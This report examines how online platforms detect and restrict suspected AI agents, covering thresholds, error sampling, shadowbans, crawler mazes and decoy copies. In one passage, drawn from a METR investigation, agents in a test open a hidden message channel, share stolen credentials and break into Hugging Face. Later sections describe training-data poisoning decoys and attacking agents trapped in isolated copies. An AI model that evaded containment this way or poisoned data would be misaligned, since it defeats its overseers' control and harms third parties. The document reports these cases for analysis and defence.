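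Even a well-calibrated estimate of 50% can mean different things. Yadav points out that when raters split evenly over a comment, they may agree on what it says but disagree about whether it is acceptable. Reviewers could disagree in the same way about an agent that buys concert tickets for resale. More evidence about the account wouldn't settle that disagreement, so the platform has to decide what counts as harm and define it in its rules.

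The losses are harder to estimate than the probabilities. A small forum and a payment service may use identical detectors but need very different thresholds, because a missed fraudster does little harm to a forum and a member removed by mistake can join another one. The losses also vary between users of the same platform. Suspension may be trivial for someone who logs in twice a year and ruinous for someone who finds all their customers there. A platform could require stronger evidence before suspending an established seller, though that would make old accounts more valuable to thieves.

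The formula also adds up losses that fall on different people. Other users lose money to a scam, while the owner of an innocent account bears most of the harm from a wrongful suspension. The platform chooses the numbers but bears only part of either loss. If it counts only its own losses, it may value a lost customer at a few dollars of advertising revenue and suspend accounts on weak evidence.

Errors may also concentrate on a small group. Suppose 2% of the people on the illustrative network use dictation software, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of them. The network's overall false-positive rate could still be 1%, but this group would receive 1,960 of the 9,800 wrong flags, a fifth of the total. Each member would be about twelve times as likely as anyone else to have to prove they are human. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found a similar problem in commercial text-moderation tools, which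 over-moderate some group-targeted speech and language varieties and under-moderate others. Customers of these tools set the decision threshold themselves, and a customer that can't afford human reviewers may delete everything above it.

The network could require more evidence before acting against people who dictate, but it would have to identify them, and operators of harmful agents could imitate them. Offering a verification method that works well with dictation software would avoid both problems.

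A platform that doesn't want to put a number on the harm each error does can instead set an error budget, which limits how often each error may occur. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) does this for a system that allows a post, flags it, or sends it to a reviewer. The system may allow at most 5% of hateful posts and flag at most 10% of the others, and within those limits it sends as few posts as possible to reviewers. The limit for missed hate is stricter because the paper treats that error as more serious.

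Percentages can mislead when the two classes differ greatly in size. On the illustrative network, the same budgets, which seem lenient towards harmful agents, would let the detector miss only 250 of them but wrongly flag 99,500 innocent accounts. A platform that uses error budgets should state them as numbers of accounts as well as percentages.

### Which error is worse

*Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) argues that platforms can't avoid mistakes at their scale, so they have to choose which kind they prefer. Facebook took action on more than 105 million pieces of content in the last quarter of 2020, not counting spam and fake accounts. According to Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, the company's policy teams compared the false-positive rates of different rules before adopting one.

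The case for erring towards leniency starts with the harm that wrongful restrictions do to speech. American courts strongly prefer to avoid such restrictions, and Douek quotes the legal scholar John Hart Ely's summary of First Amendment doctrine, "that false-positives are not to be tolerated". People who expect to be punished for lawful speech may stop speaking, so the loss extends far beyond those actually punished. People who use an agent to write or post might likewise stop posting if a network suspended accounts for looking automated.

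Errors do more harm when a measure is applied at scale. SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* criticises proposals by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, to have automated tools look for illegal and harmful content. Tuning a tool to catch more of this content usually makes it flag more lawful speech too, and SCL argues that it doesn't take many such errors to interfere disproportionately with freedom of expression. The objection is to the means, so a good aim, such as protecting children, doesn't answer it.

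Leniency also makes sense because a platform often gets another chance to stop a harmful account. It can watch what the account does next, check a payment, or wait for a complaint, but a person who loses an account may immediately lose contacts and customers. Douek doesn't accept the American preference as a general rule for platforms, because other users have interests too. However, Douek argues that removing an account requires much stronger procedural protections than adding a link to a post.

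The opposing argument is that missed harm can grow. Xiong and colleagues write that false positives erode trust, while false negatives let harms scale. YouTube acted on this view at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when it sent its human reviewers home. Its *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes a choice between limiting enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could check and letting software remove videos without review. YouTube chose the software, and removals more than doubled from one quarter to the next. For violent extremism and child safety, it deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

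Douek considers this an unusually easy choice, because spam and harmful misinformation would have made platforms unusable if they had cut back their automated tools along with their reviewers. But YouTube also made its mistakes less harmful. When software removed a video without human review, YouTube generally did not give the account a strike, a mark that can lead to termination. In the formula, YouTube both accepted a lower *p* and lowered *C*.

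The strongest recent evidence that missed agents can do great harm comes from an attack in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. But about 1,200 found they could leave one another messages by creating directories in a shared software store, which required only the permissions for installing software. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

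The attack grew because agents shared what they found. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them for the others. The next day it found a way to make Hugging Face's server return private data. After another agent reproduced the method, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined the attack. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly took part.

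The threshold formula gives each account its own fixed *B*, which can be far too low for agents that communicate. Early in the attack, stopping the agent that found the credentials might have prevented much of what the others did. However, METR's figures don't show how common harmful agents are on an ordinary platform. The agents ran on a few models from one company, many had been given an impossible task by mistake, and METR studied only those that used the message board.

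Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attackers reached some of the company's internal datasets and several credentials. The company had to rebuild the affected machines and replace the credentials, but it found no sign that the attackers had tampered with its public models. The disclosure also describes the opposite error. When Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests for containing real attack commands. The filters couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own computers.

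The risk of mass harm can change which measure is best. Suppose each harmful agent on the illustrative network did 50 times as much damage, and verification still prevented 60% of it. Suspension would then beat verification at 16.3%, so the network should suspend all 28,800 flagged accounts, although five in six are innocent. This reasoning is sound if the damage figure is right. But a platform could justify almost any measure by assuming a large enough disaster, so a platform that makes this argument should show the basis for its damage estimate.

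Even then, permanent suspension is rarely the only way to prevent the damage. The network could freeze posting and payments for an hour while it investigates, which would stop fast-moving harm and disrupt the 24,050 innocent accounts much less. The threat of mass harm is therefore a good reason to act early on weak evidence with a measure the platform can quickly undo, but a much weaker reason to keep an account closed when no further evidence turns up.

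The people who set thresholds may not weigh the two errors evenly. Djulbegovic and colleagues gave 41 participants, nearly all of them practising physicians, descriptions of patients and told them the probability above which treatment was justified. As the threshold model predicts, fewer chose to treat when the benefit was smaller relative to the harm. But a model that also included anticipated regret predicted their decisions better. A platform's managers may similarly fear one fraud that makes the news more than hundreds of wrongful suspensions that nobody hears about. If they write down the losses they assumed, other people can at least question them.

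### Measuring errors after acting

Once a platform has acted, it can check how often it was wrong, but appeals alone are weak evidence of the overall error rate. Suppose a platform restricts 10,000 accounts, 600 of them appeal, and 300 win. If it decided those appeals correctly, 300 restrictions were wrong and 300 were right. Nothing is known about the other 9,400, so the error rate could be anywhere from 3% to 97%.

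The 50% success rate doesn't narrow this range, because the people who appeal aren't a random sample of those restricted. Innocent people may be more likely to appeal because they have a better case, but they may also give up on a long form, or never appeal because the platform hid the restriction from them. Someone who runs a thousand fake accounts can have software file the appeals.

YouTube's pandemic figures show the same problem on a real platform. It removed about 11 million videos in the second quarter of 2020, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). Uploaders appealed 325,000 removals and won 161,000 of those appeals, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. Because most removals were never appealed, the error rate could be anywhere between 1.5% and 98.5%, judging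 by appeals alone. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% in the previous quarter to about 50%, which fits YouTube's statement that it had accepted more mistakes but doesn't show how many it made.

The same caution applies to the largest set of figures on appeals. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users in the EU had appealed. This shows that platforms made tens of millions of decisions that they later thought wrong, but not that 30% of all their decisions were wrong, because the figure covers only decisions that users appealed.

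Outside reviewers can't easily fill the gap for suspended accounts. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between users and platforms, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) says that in the vast majority of suspension cases, platforms didn't provide the content the Centre needed to review their decisions independently.

A random sample gives a much better estimate of the error rate. Suppose the platform picks 400 of the 10,000 restricted accounts at random, investigates each one carefully, and finds that it restricted 60 wrongly. The estimated error rate is 60/400, or 15%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400), or about 3.5 percentage points. Between about 1,150 and 1,850 of the restrictions were probably wrong, although only 300 people had won an appeal. To reduce the margin to one point, the platform would have to review about 4,900 cases.

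Meta uses random samples in this way for posts that it has removed. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers label each sampled post as violating the rules or not. If two reviewers judge the same post and disagree, a third decides. Precision is the share of removals that were correct. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), it averaged about 91% on Facebook, meaning roughly one removal in eleven was a mistake, and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026.

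Meta also says, in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content on its platforms. This figure sounds far better because it counts all posts, most of which are never candidates for removal. Both kinds of figure are useful, but the share of flags that are wrong would matter more to someone who has just received a suspension notice. On the illustrative network, the detector wrongly flags 1% of people, and those people make up 34% of everyone it flags.

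An error rate averaged over all measures can hide the worst mistakes. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. Meta therefore measures precision separately for each type of violation before adding up the errors. For the same reason, a platform that restricts suspected agents should sample suspensions separately from verification requests. It should also record whether each mistake was about automation or about harm.

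If 2% of restricted accounts belong to people who use dictation software, a random sample of 400 will contain only about eight such accounts. To measure the error rate for this group, the platform would have to review more accounts from the group and then give them less weight in the overall average.

The platform also has to keep sampling. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a software bug more than doubled the company's false positives for a very brief period in the last quarter of 2025. A review of 400 cases from another month would have missed the increase.

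All of this depends on the reviewers judging accounts correctly. A reviewer who sees the detector's score may just agree with it, and one who sees only the typing patterns the detector used may make the same mistake. The platform can hide the score and mix in accounts that the detector did not flag. It can also collect better evidence for the sample than would be practical for every account, for example by contacting account holders directly.

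A sample of restricted accounts can't show how many harmful agents the platform missed. On the illustrative network, the detector did not flag 971,200 accounts, of which 250 are harmful agents, or about one in 3,900. A random sample of 400 unflagged accounts would probably contain none. The network would learn more by sampling mainly accounts that scored just below the threshold. It could also check whether the detector had flagged the accounts responsible for confirmed fraud, though that would leave out any harm that nobody noticed.

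## Restricting accounts secretly through shadowbans and degraded messages

A seller can appeal a suspension because the platform has told them about it, but a platform gives no such notice when it shadowbans an account or secretly degrades its messages.

Platforms restrict accounts secretly mainly so that the operator of a harmful account keeps using it instead of opening another. But innocent users whose accounts are restricted don't notice either, so the results depend heavily on whether they or the harmful operators find out first.

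### How shadowbans work

The most severe shadowban is a ghost ban, in which the platform shows a new post to its author but to no one else. *Shadowbanning* (2024) describes three milder kinds. A search ban removes an account or its posts from the platform's search results. A search suggestion ban keeps the account's name out of the suggestions that appear as someone types in the search box. Downtiering makes posts harder to come across, for example by hiding replies behind a "show more replies" button or recommending the posts to fewer people. *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (Blog of the APA, 2025) adds hashtag unlinking, which keeps a post from appearing when people look up a hashtag it contains.

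Under milder shadowbans, existing followers can usually still read an account's posts. This does little for an agent with a new account, which has few followers and needs search, replies and recommendations to reach anyone. An established business would keep its regular customers but might stop finding new ones.

Shadowbanning is older than social networks. In the mid-1980s, the bulletin board software Citadel had a "twit bit", a setting that let a troublesome user keep writing messages that no other member could see. The word "shadowban" dates from 2001. Hojati and Nault's *Content Moderation with Shadowbanning* quotes a 2006 description by Michael Pryor, whose company made the project-tracking software FogBugz. FogBugz hid a troublemaker's posts from everyone else, and the troublemaker eventually left because nobody replied.

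Pryor was counting on a person losing patience. An AI agent doesn't get bored, so a shadowban has to affect its operator, who keeps paying for computing and accounts that reach almost nobody.

On large networks today, a ranking system chooses which posts each user sees. A low enough rank has much the same effect as a ghost ban, and the poster sees a low view count in both cases. This makes it hard to separate ordinary ranking from shadowbanning. *Shadowbanning* distinguishes them by purpose: a recommendation system is meant to find posts that people will like, while a shadowban acts on signs that a post is unwanted.

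### Which platforms admit to shadowbanning

Platforms can often deny shadowbanning by defining it narrowly. *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* recounts that in 2018 Twitter, now called X, briefly stopped suggesting the names of several prominent Republicans in its search bar. In a statement quoted in Hot Air's *Twitter* (2018), the company denied shadowbanning, which it defined as secretly hiding posts from everyone except their author. It said users could always see posts from accounts they followed, though they might have to visit the profile. That definition doesn't cover removing a name from search suggestions. *Revealing The Secret Power* (Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues, 2026) reports that X's terms of service began to acknowledge reduced visibility in 2024.

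According to *Shadowbanning*, Reddit is the only platform that openly confirms using traditional shadowbans. Reddit introduced visible suspensions in 2015 to replace sitewide shadowbans, but the volunteers who moderate its forums can still hide a user's posts there.

More platforms admit to downranking. Facebook and Instagram said in 2018 that they reduced the reach of "borderline" content, and YouTube, Twitter, LinkedIn and TikTok later announced similar measures, according to The Conversation's *What is shadowbanning?* In *Do Not Recommend*, Gillespie (2022) calls all these techniques "reduction" and finds that YouTube and Facebook have acknowledged them most clearly.

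A platform can announce a policy and still apply it secretly. A user may know that Facebook demotes some posts without knowing that it has demoted theirs. But restrictions aren't secret everywhere. Instagram shows users some of them on an Account Status page, and EU law requires platforms to give reasons for many restrictions.

### Delaying and dropping messages

Suppose a suspected agent on a marketplace asks a seller whether a bicycle is still available. The platform's server accepts the message and returns the usual confirmation. It can then hold the message for an hour, discard it, put it in a folder the seller rarely opens, or list it below messages from trusted buyers.

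A short delay does the least damage if the suspicion is wrong. It also gives the platform time to learn more. For example, the platform may notice that an agent has sent the same story to 500 sellers before the first seller reads it.

There is little public evidence that platforms degrade messages from suspected AI agents, and even less about how well it works. The known examples are older and not specific to AI agents. Hojati and Nault cite reports that Craigslist, a classified ads site, sometimes sends an advertiser a confirmation and shows the ad in their account but never displays it publicly. The Chinese messaging service WeChat has dropped messages containing politically sensitive words while letting the sender believe they had arrived. Instagram reduces the reach of unlabeled AI personas, but this affects their posts, not their private messages.

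X has acted against chatbots much more openly. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* describes how X's head of product, Nikita Bier, spent 24 hours posting about the platform's measures against spam, including removing 42,000 accounts in one sweep. The chatbots' operators could read these posts too, so X may have gained public trust but lost some of the element of surprise.

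Dropping a message also harms its recipient. If the question about the bicycle came from a user's agent, the seller loses a sale. The agent tells its user that it has contacted the seller, and the user concludes that the seller is rude. An agent that gets no reply may also resend the question, which adds to the traffic the platform wanted to reduce. Sending the message to a spam folder also hides the restriction from the sender, but it avoids some of this harm because the recipient can still find the message.

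### The case for secrecy

An operator whose account is banned knows to open a new one. A ban also reveals what the platform can detect. An operator who runs a hundred accounts with slightly different posting habits can see which ones get banned and copy the habits of the rest. A shadowban hides this information until the operator notices the restriction.

Even some critics accept the argument in limited cases. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, studied shadowbanning in 2022 and found cases where platforms might keep quiet to stop people from exploiting weaknesses in moderation, Thakur reports in *New CDT research on "Shadowbanning"*. The CDT recommended that platforms shadowban only when strictly necessary to protect their safety and integrity, and that they publish the circumstances in which they do it.

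An example with invented numbers shows how much secrecy might help. Suppose a visible harmful account causes one unit of harm a day, and the platform takes five days to detect each new account. If the platform bans the account, the operator notices after one day and opens another. If the platform shadowbans it instead, the account's reach falls by 80% and the operator takes 15 days to notice.

| Response | Loss before detection | Loss until the operator notices | Days until the next account | Average loss per day |
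|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, noticed after 1 day | 5 | 0 | 6 | 0.83 |
| Shadowban, noticed after 15 days | 5 | 3 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Shadowban, noticed after 1 day | 5 | 0.2 | 6 | 0.87 |

The shadowban more than halves the average loss, even though the restricted account still reaches some people. But if the operator checks every day, the shadowban is slightly worse than a ban. It is better than a ban only when the operator takes more than about 1.3 days to notice.

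For several kinds of shadowban, though, an operator can check very quickly whether its accounts are affected. For *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020) built a program that tested Twitter profiles for search suggestion bans, search bans and ghost bans. It ran on 86 machines and tested about 100 profiles a second, and the researchers report that Twitter did not slow it down.

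A small cut in recommendations is harder to detect because view counts vary from post to post, but an operator who earns money from clicks or sales will notice when they stop. Most innocent users have neither a testing program nor a sales target, so the people most likely to discover a shadowban are often those the platform most wanted to hide it from.

### Counting the innocent users

Suppose an openly restricted innocent user loses 1 unit of value a day for three days and then wins an appeal, for a total loss of 3. Suppose a shadowbanned innocent user loses only 0.8 units a day but doesn't notice for at least 60 days. The shadowbanned user loses at least 48 units, so secrecy increases the loss by at least 45.

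Over the same 60 days, a harmful operator causes a loss of 50 if the platform uses bans and 24 if it uses shadowbans that take 15 days to notice, so secrecy reduces the loss by 26 for each harmful operator. If *p* is the share of restricted accounts that are harmful, secrecy reduces the total loss only when 26*p* is larger than 45(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 45/71 (about 63%).

On the illustrative network from the previous section, only 16.5% of flagged accounts are harmful, so secrecy would do far more harm than good. If more than 63% were harmful, a secret restriction would be better than an open one by this calculation, but asking the account to verify that a person is behind it might be better than either.

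Shadowbans usually last between one day and two weeks, according to *Shaping opinions in social networks with shadow banning* (Chen and Zaman, 2024). Suppose the platform lifts each shadowban after a week and takes five days to detect the account again if it is harmful. Over 60 days, a harmful operator causes a loss of 32, so secrecy saves 18 compared with bans. An innocent user loses 5.6, only 2.6 more than under an open restriction, and the threshold falls to about 13%. On these numbers, a one-week shadowban would be worth keeping secret even on the illustrative network.

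But this assumes the platform makes the mistake only once. Someone who dictates their posts will look just as automated the following week. If the detector flags the same innocent user again after every five days of freedom, the user serves five shadowbans in 60 days and loses 28. The threshold then rises to about 58%. An expiry date therefore helps people flagged by chance much more than people whose ordinary habits look automated.

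### Whom shadowbans affect

Twitter long described its visibility problems as bugs, and Le Merrer and colleagues tested that explanation in April 2020. They started with four groups of accounts: randomly chosen users, accounts an outside website had listed as bots, celebrities, and members of the French parliament. They then used replies and reposts to find each account's contacts, and those contacts' own contacts, and tested more than 2.5 million profiles in all.

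The program found restrictions on 2.34% of profiles in the networks around random users, 1.97% around listed bots, 0.74% around celebrities and 0.50% around French members of parliament. These figures give no sign that restrictions were concentrated around known bots, but they cover whole networks of contacts, so they don't show how often Twitter restricted the bots themselves. Ghost bans were also much rarer than milder restrictions, with 3,681 cases compared with 41,071 search suggestion bans.

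Restricted accounts tended to be in contact with one another. In the random sample, a contact of a restricted account had a 9.3% chance of being restricted too, about four times the overall rate. Around one user, 45% of 703 accounts were restricted. Le Merrer and colleagues conclude that a bug affecting users at random is very unlikely to explain this. Their test doesn't rule out a bug triggered by a particular language or kind of link, which would also produce clusters because people who talk to each other often use the same language and post similar links.

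Shadowbanned accounts would appear in clusters if a platform had found a coordinated network of agents, but also if it had restricted people for associating with the wrong accounts. The public data don't show which of these happened, and someone whose friends have been shadowbanned can't tell either.

In *An audit of Twitter's shadowban sanctions in the United States*, Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2021) looked more directly at what restricted accounts had in common. They checked 41,092 American accounts six times over a year and found that Twitter had restricted 6.2% at least once. This is higher than Le Merrer and colleagues' figure, partly because it covers a year instead of one moment and counts hidden replies.

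Accounts with a high score on Botometer, a bot-scoring tool, were more likely to have search suggestion bans, search bans and ghost bans, but less likely to have hidden replies. Verified accounts were less likely to have any of these four restrictions. Frequent posting was associated with most of them, so very active people may have been at risk too. The study's summary lists rude or abusive posting among the predictors of shadowbans, but the detailed results link it to fewer search bans and ghost bans.

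The audit suggests that Twitter targeted automation, or behaviour that resembles it, but doesn't show what share of the restricted accounts were bots or harmful bots. It also leaves out accounts that Twitter had already suspended or their owners had deleted, so the most obvious bots may be missing. In a follow-up using the same audits, *Are shadowbans effective in checking the spread of misinformation?*, Jaidka, Churina and colleagues found that hashtags such as #Pride and #BLM were associated with shadowbans in 2020 but not in 2021, so a user who had worked out the rule in 2020 could have been wrong about it a year later.

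Galeazzi and colleagues used view counts instead of search tests, so they could look for reduced visibility even in posts that still appeared in search. They analysed more than 40 million posts about the war in Ukraine and the 2024 American election. To account for differences in popularity, they divided each post's views by its author's follower count. In the Ukraine data, the median was 0.246 views per follower for original posts without a link and 0.033 for posts linking to a news site. The difference was smaller in the election data, and neither dataset showed a consistent penalty for one political side.

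The Ukraine data also contained an unusual cluster of posts with similarly low visibility. Most came from a few accounts that X labelled as automated, so Galeazzi and colleagues suggest that X may have been limiting them. The low visibility could also be because these accounts posted many dull links or had many inactive followers. If X did limit them, it was penalising accounts already publicly labelled as automated, which gives operators a reason not to declare their agents.

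All of this evidence comes from before personal agents such as Muse were common. The two audits and the analysis of view counts also measured only who lost visibility, not whether banned or shadowbanned operators returned sooner. A platform would need that comparison to replace the 15-day figure in the example with a measured one.

### Suspicion and trust

Nearly one in ten American social media users believe that a platform has shadowbanned them, according to the CDT's survey. Of those, 39% attributed this to their political views and 29% to their positions on social issues. The group was disproportionately male, Republican, Hispanic or non-cisgender. Some of these beliefs are surely wrong, but users usually have no way to check. *Shadowbanning* reviews research describing people who became anxious, censored themselves, lost income or left a platform.

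Once people know that hidden restrictions exist, any fall in views can look like one. *Crypto Users Are Seeing Less Crypto Content on X* (Bashir, 2026) reports that in January 2026, cryptocurrency users accused X's Nikita Bier of deliberately suppressing their posts. Others blamed rising bot activity and a general decline in interest. If X still ranks posts with links as low as Galeazzi and colleagues found, some people who share a lot of articles may also think X has singled them out.

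Some users try to police bots themselves. In *Call the (Bot-)Police*, Schäfer (2025) studied three Instagram accounts that hunted bots, partly because their owners found Instagram's enforcement opaque and unreliable. The owners lured suspected bots into interacting with them, published the usernames and reported the accounts to Instagram. Schäfer calls this digital vigilantism and warns that it can harm other users. The hunters accuse accounts publicly with even less evidence than the platform has.

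Secrecy may benefit a platform even when it doesn't benefit users. In Hojati and Nault's economic model, users enjoy posting and reading but may dislike extreme posts, and the platform earns money from advertising. A platform that shadowbans attracts more users and makes more profit than one that openly removes posts, largely because people with extreme views stay and keep posting. The shadowbanning platform also usually restricts more content. These benefits last as long as users don't believe too strongly that shadowbanning happens, so the platform has no reason to reveal it.

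Shadowbanning can also benefit society in the model if users moderately suspect it. But when Hojati and Nault assumed that people with more extreme views suspected it more strongly, social welfare was always lower than with open removal or no moderation. The model concerns extreme content, not AI agents, but the same conflict of interest could arise with agents, because a network that hides a suspected agent's posts can still count the account as active.

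Secrecy would also make it hard to detect a platform that used shadowbans for its own ends. Chen and Zaman simulated such a platform on two networks of 30,000 Twitter users, one drawn from discussion of the 2016 American election and the other from discussion of the Gilets Jaunes protests in France. Each user had an opinion between 0 and 1, which moved slightly towards the opinions in the posts they saw, but only when those opinions were already close to their own. Every day for a simulated year, the platform chose which followers would miss which users' posts. It could reduce the flow of posts between users and their followers by no more than 5% on average.

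When the simulated platform used shadowbans to raise the average opinion, it rose by 9% in one network and 12% in the other, compared with no shadowbanning. When the platform tried to drive people apart instead, the variance of their opinions increased by 40% and 60%. Even limited hidden restriction could therefore have a large effect in the right conditions. The percentages aren't forecasts, though, because the simulated platform knew everyone's opinion and how people responded to posts, which a real one would not.

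The policy for raising the average opinion could also look politically neutral in a count of restricted accounts by party, because people on both sides lose some of their audience. The platform hides a post from any reader whose opinion is higher than the author's, so even a keen Trump supporter's posts are hidden from a keener one. The CDT recommends giving outside researchers data to verify what platforms say about shadowbanning. Researchers could detect this kind of policy only if the data showed which readers each post was hidden from.

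## Sending suspected agents to decoys

A decoy gives a suspected agent a false response instead of dropping its message without a reply. Like a shadowban, it hides the platform's suspicion, but it can also use up the operator's computing budget or let a defender watch an attack without exposing the real service.

Most of the evidence about decoys comes from crawlers and attackers. It doesn't transfer easily to agents that shop or do research for someone, because these agents report what they find to a user who may act on it.

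### Hidden links to generated pages

Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) introduced a decoy for crawlers that ignore a site's instructions. At the time, AI crawlers were sending more than 50 billion requests a day to Cloudflare's network, just under 1% of all the requests it received. Cloudflare could already block many of these crawlers, but it had found that blocking a crawler alerts its operator, who then tries another approach.

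Cloudflare prepares the decoy pages in advance, using an open-source AI model to generate a varied list of topics and then write pages about each one. It inserts hidden links to these decoys only in the real pages it sends to visitors it suspects of unauthorised scraping. A crawler that follows a link reaches a decoy that leads to more decoys, so it spends time and computing power on material unrelated to the site.

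The links also help test whether a visitor is a bot. Cloudflare hides them from view and argues that no person would follow four in a row through generated filler, so it treats a visitor who does as very likely a bot and uses the visit to improve its detection. According to Cloudflare's *AI Labyrinth*, the links carry a "nofollow" tag, so bots that respect such instructions will ignore them. Cloudflare doesn't block or challenge visitors who follow the links, but it records their details and uses them on behalf of every customer who has chosen to block AI bots.

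Cloudflare filled the maze with real scientific facts unrelated to the site, because it didn't want to spread misinformation. This limits the damage when detection is wrong, since a person who lands on an irrelevant page about cell biology loses only a minute. If the content were invented, that person could read a false drug dosage and might follow it.

The claim that people won't see the links is plausible for anyone looking at a screen. Screen readers work from the page's code, so their users might come across the links, depending on how Cloudflare hides them. The launch post describes the method only as "attributes and styling".

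Users' agents are harder to judge because many of them also read the page's underlying structure, where the links are present, and could follow a link that the user would never see. That would be good evidence of automation but no evidence of harm. An agent checking one price has little reason to go four links deep, but a research agent with broad instructions might. Cloudflare gives no figure for how often this happens. A mistake could also affect the agent on other sites, because Cloudflare shares the visitor's details across its customers.

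### Slow and endless responses

A tarpit is a program that delays visitors instead of refusing them. 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* describes Nepenthes, a tarpit for AI crawlers that a pseudonymous programmer called Aaron B released in January 2025. Each page contains dozens of links, and every link leads to another page that the program generates on request. The program also delivers each page very slowly, which, according to OSnews' *Nepenthes*, wastes the crawler's time and keeps the crawler from overloading the host. The site owner can add nonsense text, which the program builds by choosing words that often follow one another in a sample of real writing.

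*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar maze, Iocaine, by running one crawler on a local copy of it and on an ordinary site with the same page size and number of links per page. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In the maze, each request turned up more than four new addresses, and 5,053 were still unvisited when the researchers stopped the crawler at 1,500 requests. A crawler of this kind will stop in the maze only if its operator has set a limit.

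An endless site can also strain its host's server. *Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026) describes an experiment with a fictitious company's website that had practically unlimited generated pages and no throttling. The site served a billion requests in five months, peaking at about 1,500 a second, and traffic from Alibaba's Qwen crawler once overwhelmed the server. Nepenthes's delays reduce this risk, though the host still has to keep many connections open.

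Mazes also catch crawlers that do nothing wrong. Silvers's site received 151 million requests from OpenAI's GPTBot and 63 million from Anthropic's ClaudeBot, both of which identify themselves. The site had not blocked them, so these requests aren't evidence of misbehaviour. Nepenthes does not distinguish AI crawlers from search engines' crawlers, and heise online's *Nepenthes* reports the maker's warning that a site using it will probably disappear from Google's results. Zhang and colleagues found that the public Nepenthes maze had no robots.txt rule excluding crawlers, so even those that obeyed robots.txt could enter. Cloudflare is more careful on this point, because its design exempts verified crawlers and marks its links.

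The text in a maze can reach people who have never visited the site. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use for training data. In its crawls from January to June 2026, Zhang and colleagues found 564 different documents from three decoy sites, 495 of them from the Nepenthes maze. One Nepenthes page was also in FineWeb, a training dataset already filtered for quality.

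Nonsense does limited damage because readers can recognise it. Poison Fountain, another tool in the study, instead produces fluent text and plausible code with deliberate mistakes. Three researchers checked 322 samples and found false facts, broken logic or misused programming functions in 68% of them. Yet 94% of the code passed a standard set of filters for training data, almost the same share as for real code. False information planted to punish one crawler can therefore mislead, through a model trained on it, a programmer who has never heard of the site. This is a strong argument for using true content in decoys, as Cloudflare does.

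Some commercial tools offer milder options. Akamai's *Bot Manager* lets a site slow bots down when the site is busy, or send them a saved copy of a page instead of a live one. A saved product description is usually still correct, but a saved price or stock level may be out of date. Delays also add up for a user's agent. With an extra ten seconds on each of 15 pages, a three-minute shopping trip would take five and a half minutes.

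### Routing a client to an isolated copy

A site can also run a second version of its service and send chosen visitors there. In *Scraping airlines bots*, Chiapponi, Dacier and colleagues (2021) tried this on a real airline's booking system. Travel sites that had no agreement with the airline were using bots to copy its fares. Each fare search took a lot of computation, and the bots' searches didn't lead directly to a sale.

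An anti-bot service recognised one family of bots and forwarded their requests to a decoy copy of the airline's website, which used the real page layout and fares. The researchers planned to raise the fare by 5% in a randomly chosen 10% of responses. The first attempt failed when the bots' traffic collapsed within about two days, before the researchers had changed any prices. In the second attempt, the bots accepted inaccurate responses for 53 days without changing their behaviour. If a travel site showed those fares to its customers, some travellers saw prices that were 5% too high.

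In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) used an isolated copy against AI agents that break into web applications. Before any attack, two AI agents plan the defence. One reads the application's code and lists up to ten places where an attack is likely. The other designs fake pages and planted credentials, which are passwords or keys that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Planning typically took 7 to 16 minutes and cost little more than $2 per application.

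A router, which is ordinary code with fixed rules, then tracks each client. It marks a client as suspect if a request matches a known attack pattern or if the client asks for many pages that don't exist. A suspect client still reaches the real service. The router confirms the client as an attacker only on stronger evidence, such as using a planted credential, opening a decoy page, or sending attack code to one of the listed places. From that request on, it sends all the client's requests to the copy, which has its own network, storage and fake secret.

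Roh and colleagues tested the design on web applications with serious vulnerabilities, without telling the attackers what they were. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and ARTEX, an open-source attack program that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026.

| Attacker | Tasks | Real service compromised without decoys | Real service compromised with decoys | Attack worked only on the copy |
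|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40, also used to develop the defence | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX | The same 40 | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) | 14 |
| ARTEX | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 | 12 |

ARTEX didn't compromise the real service in any of its 31 valid runs with decoys, though with so few runs its true success rate could still be as high as about 11%. Nine of its first 40 tasks had no valid run with decoys, in seven cases because ARTEX used a web tool that the rules excluded. It didn't compromise the real service in those seven either.

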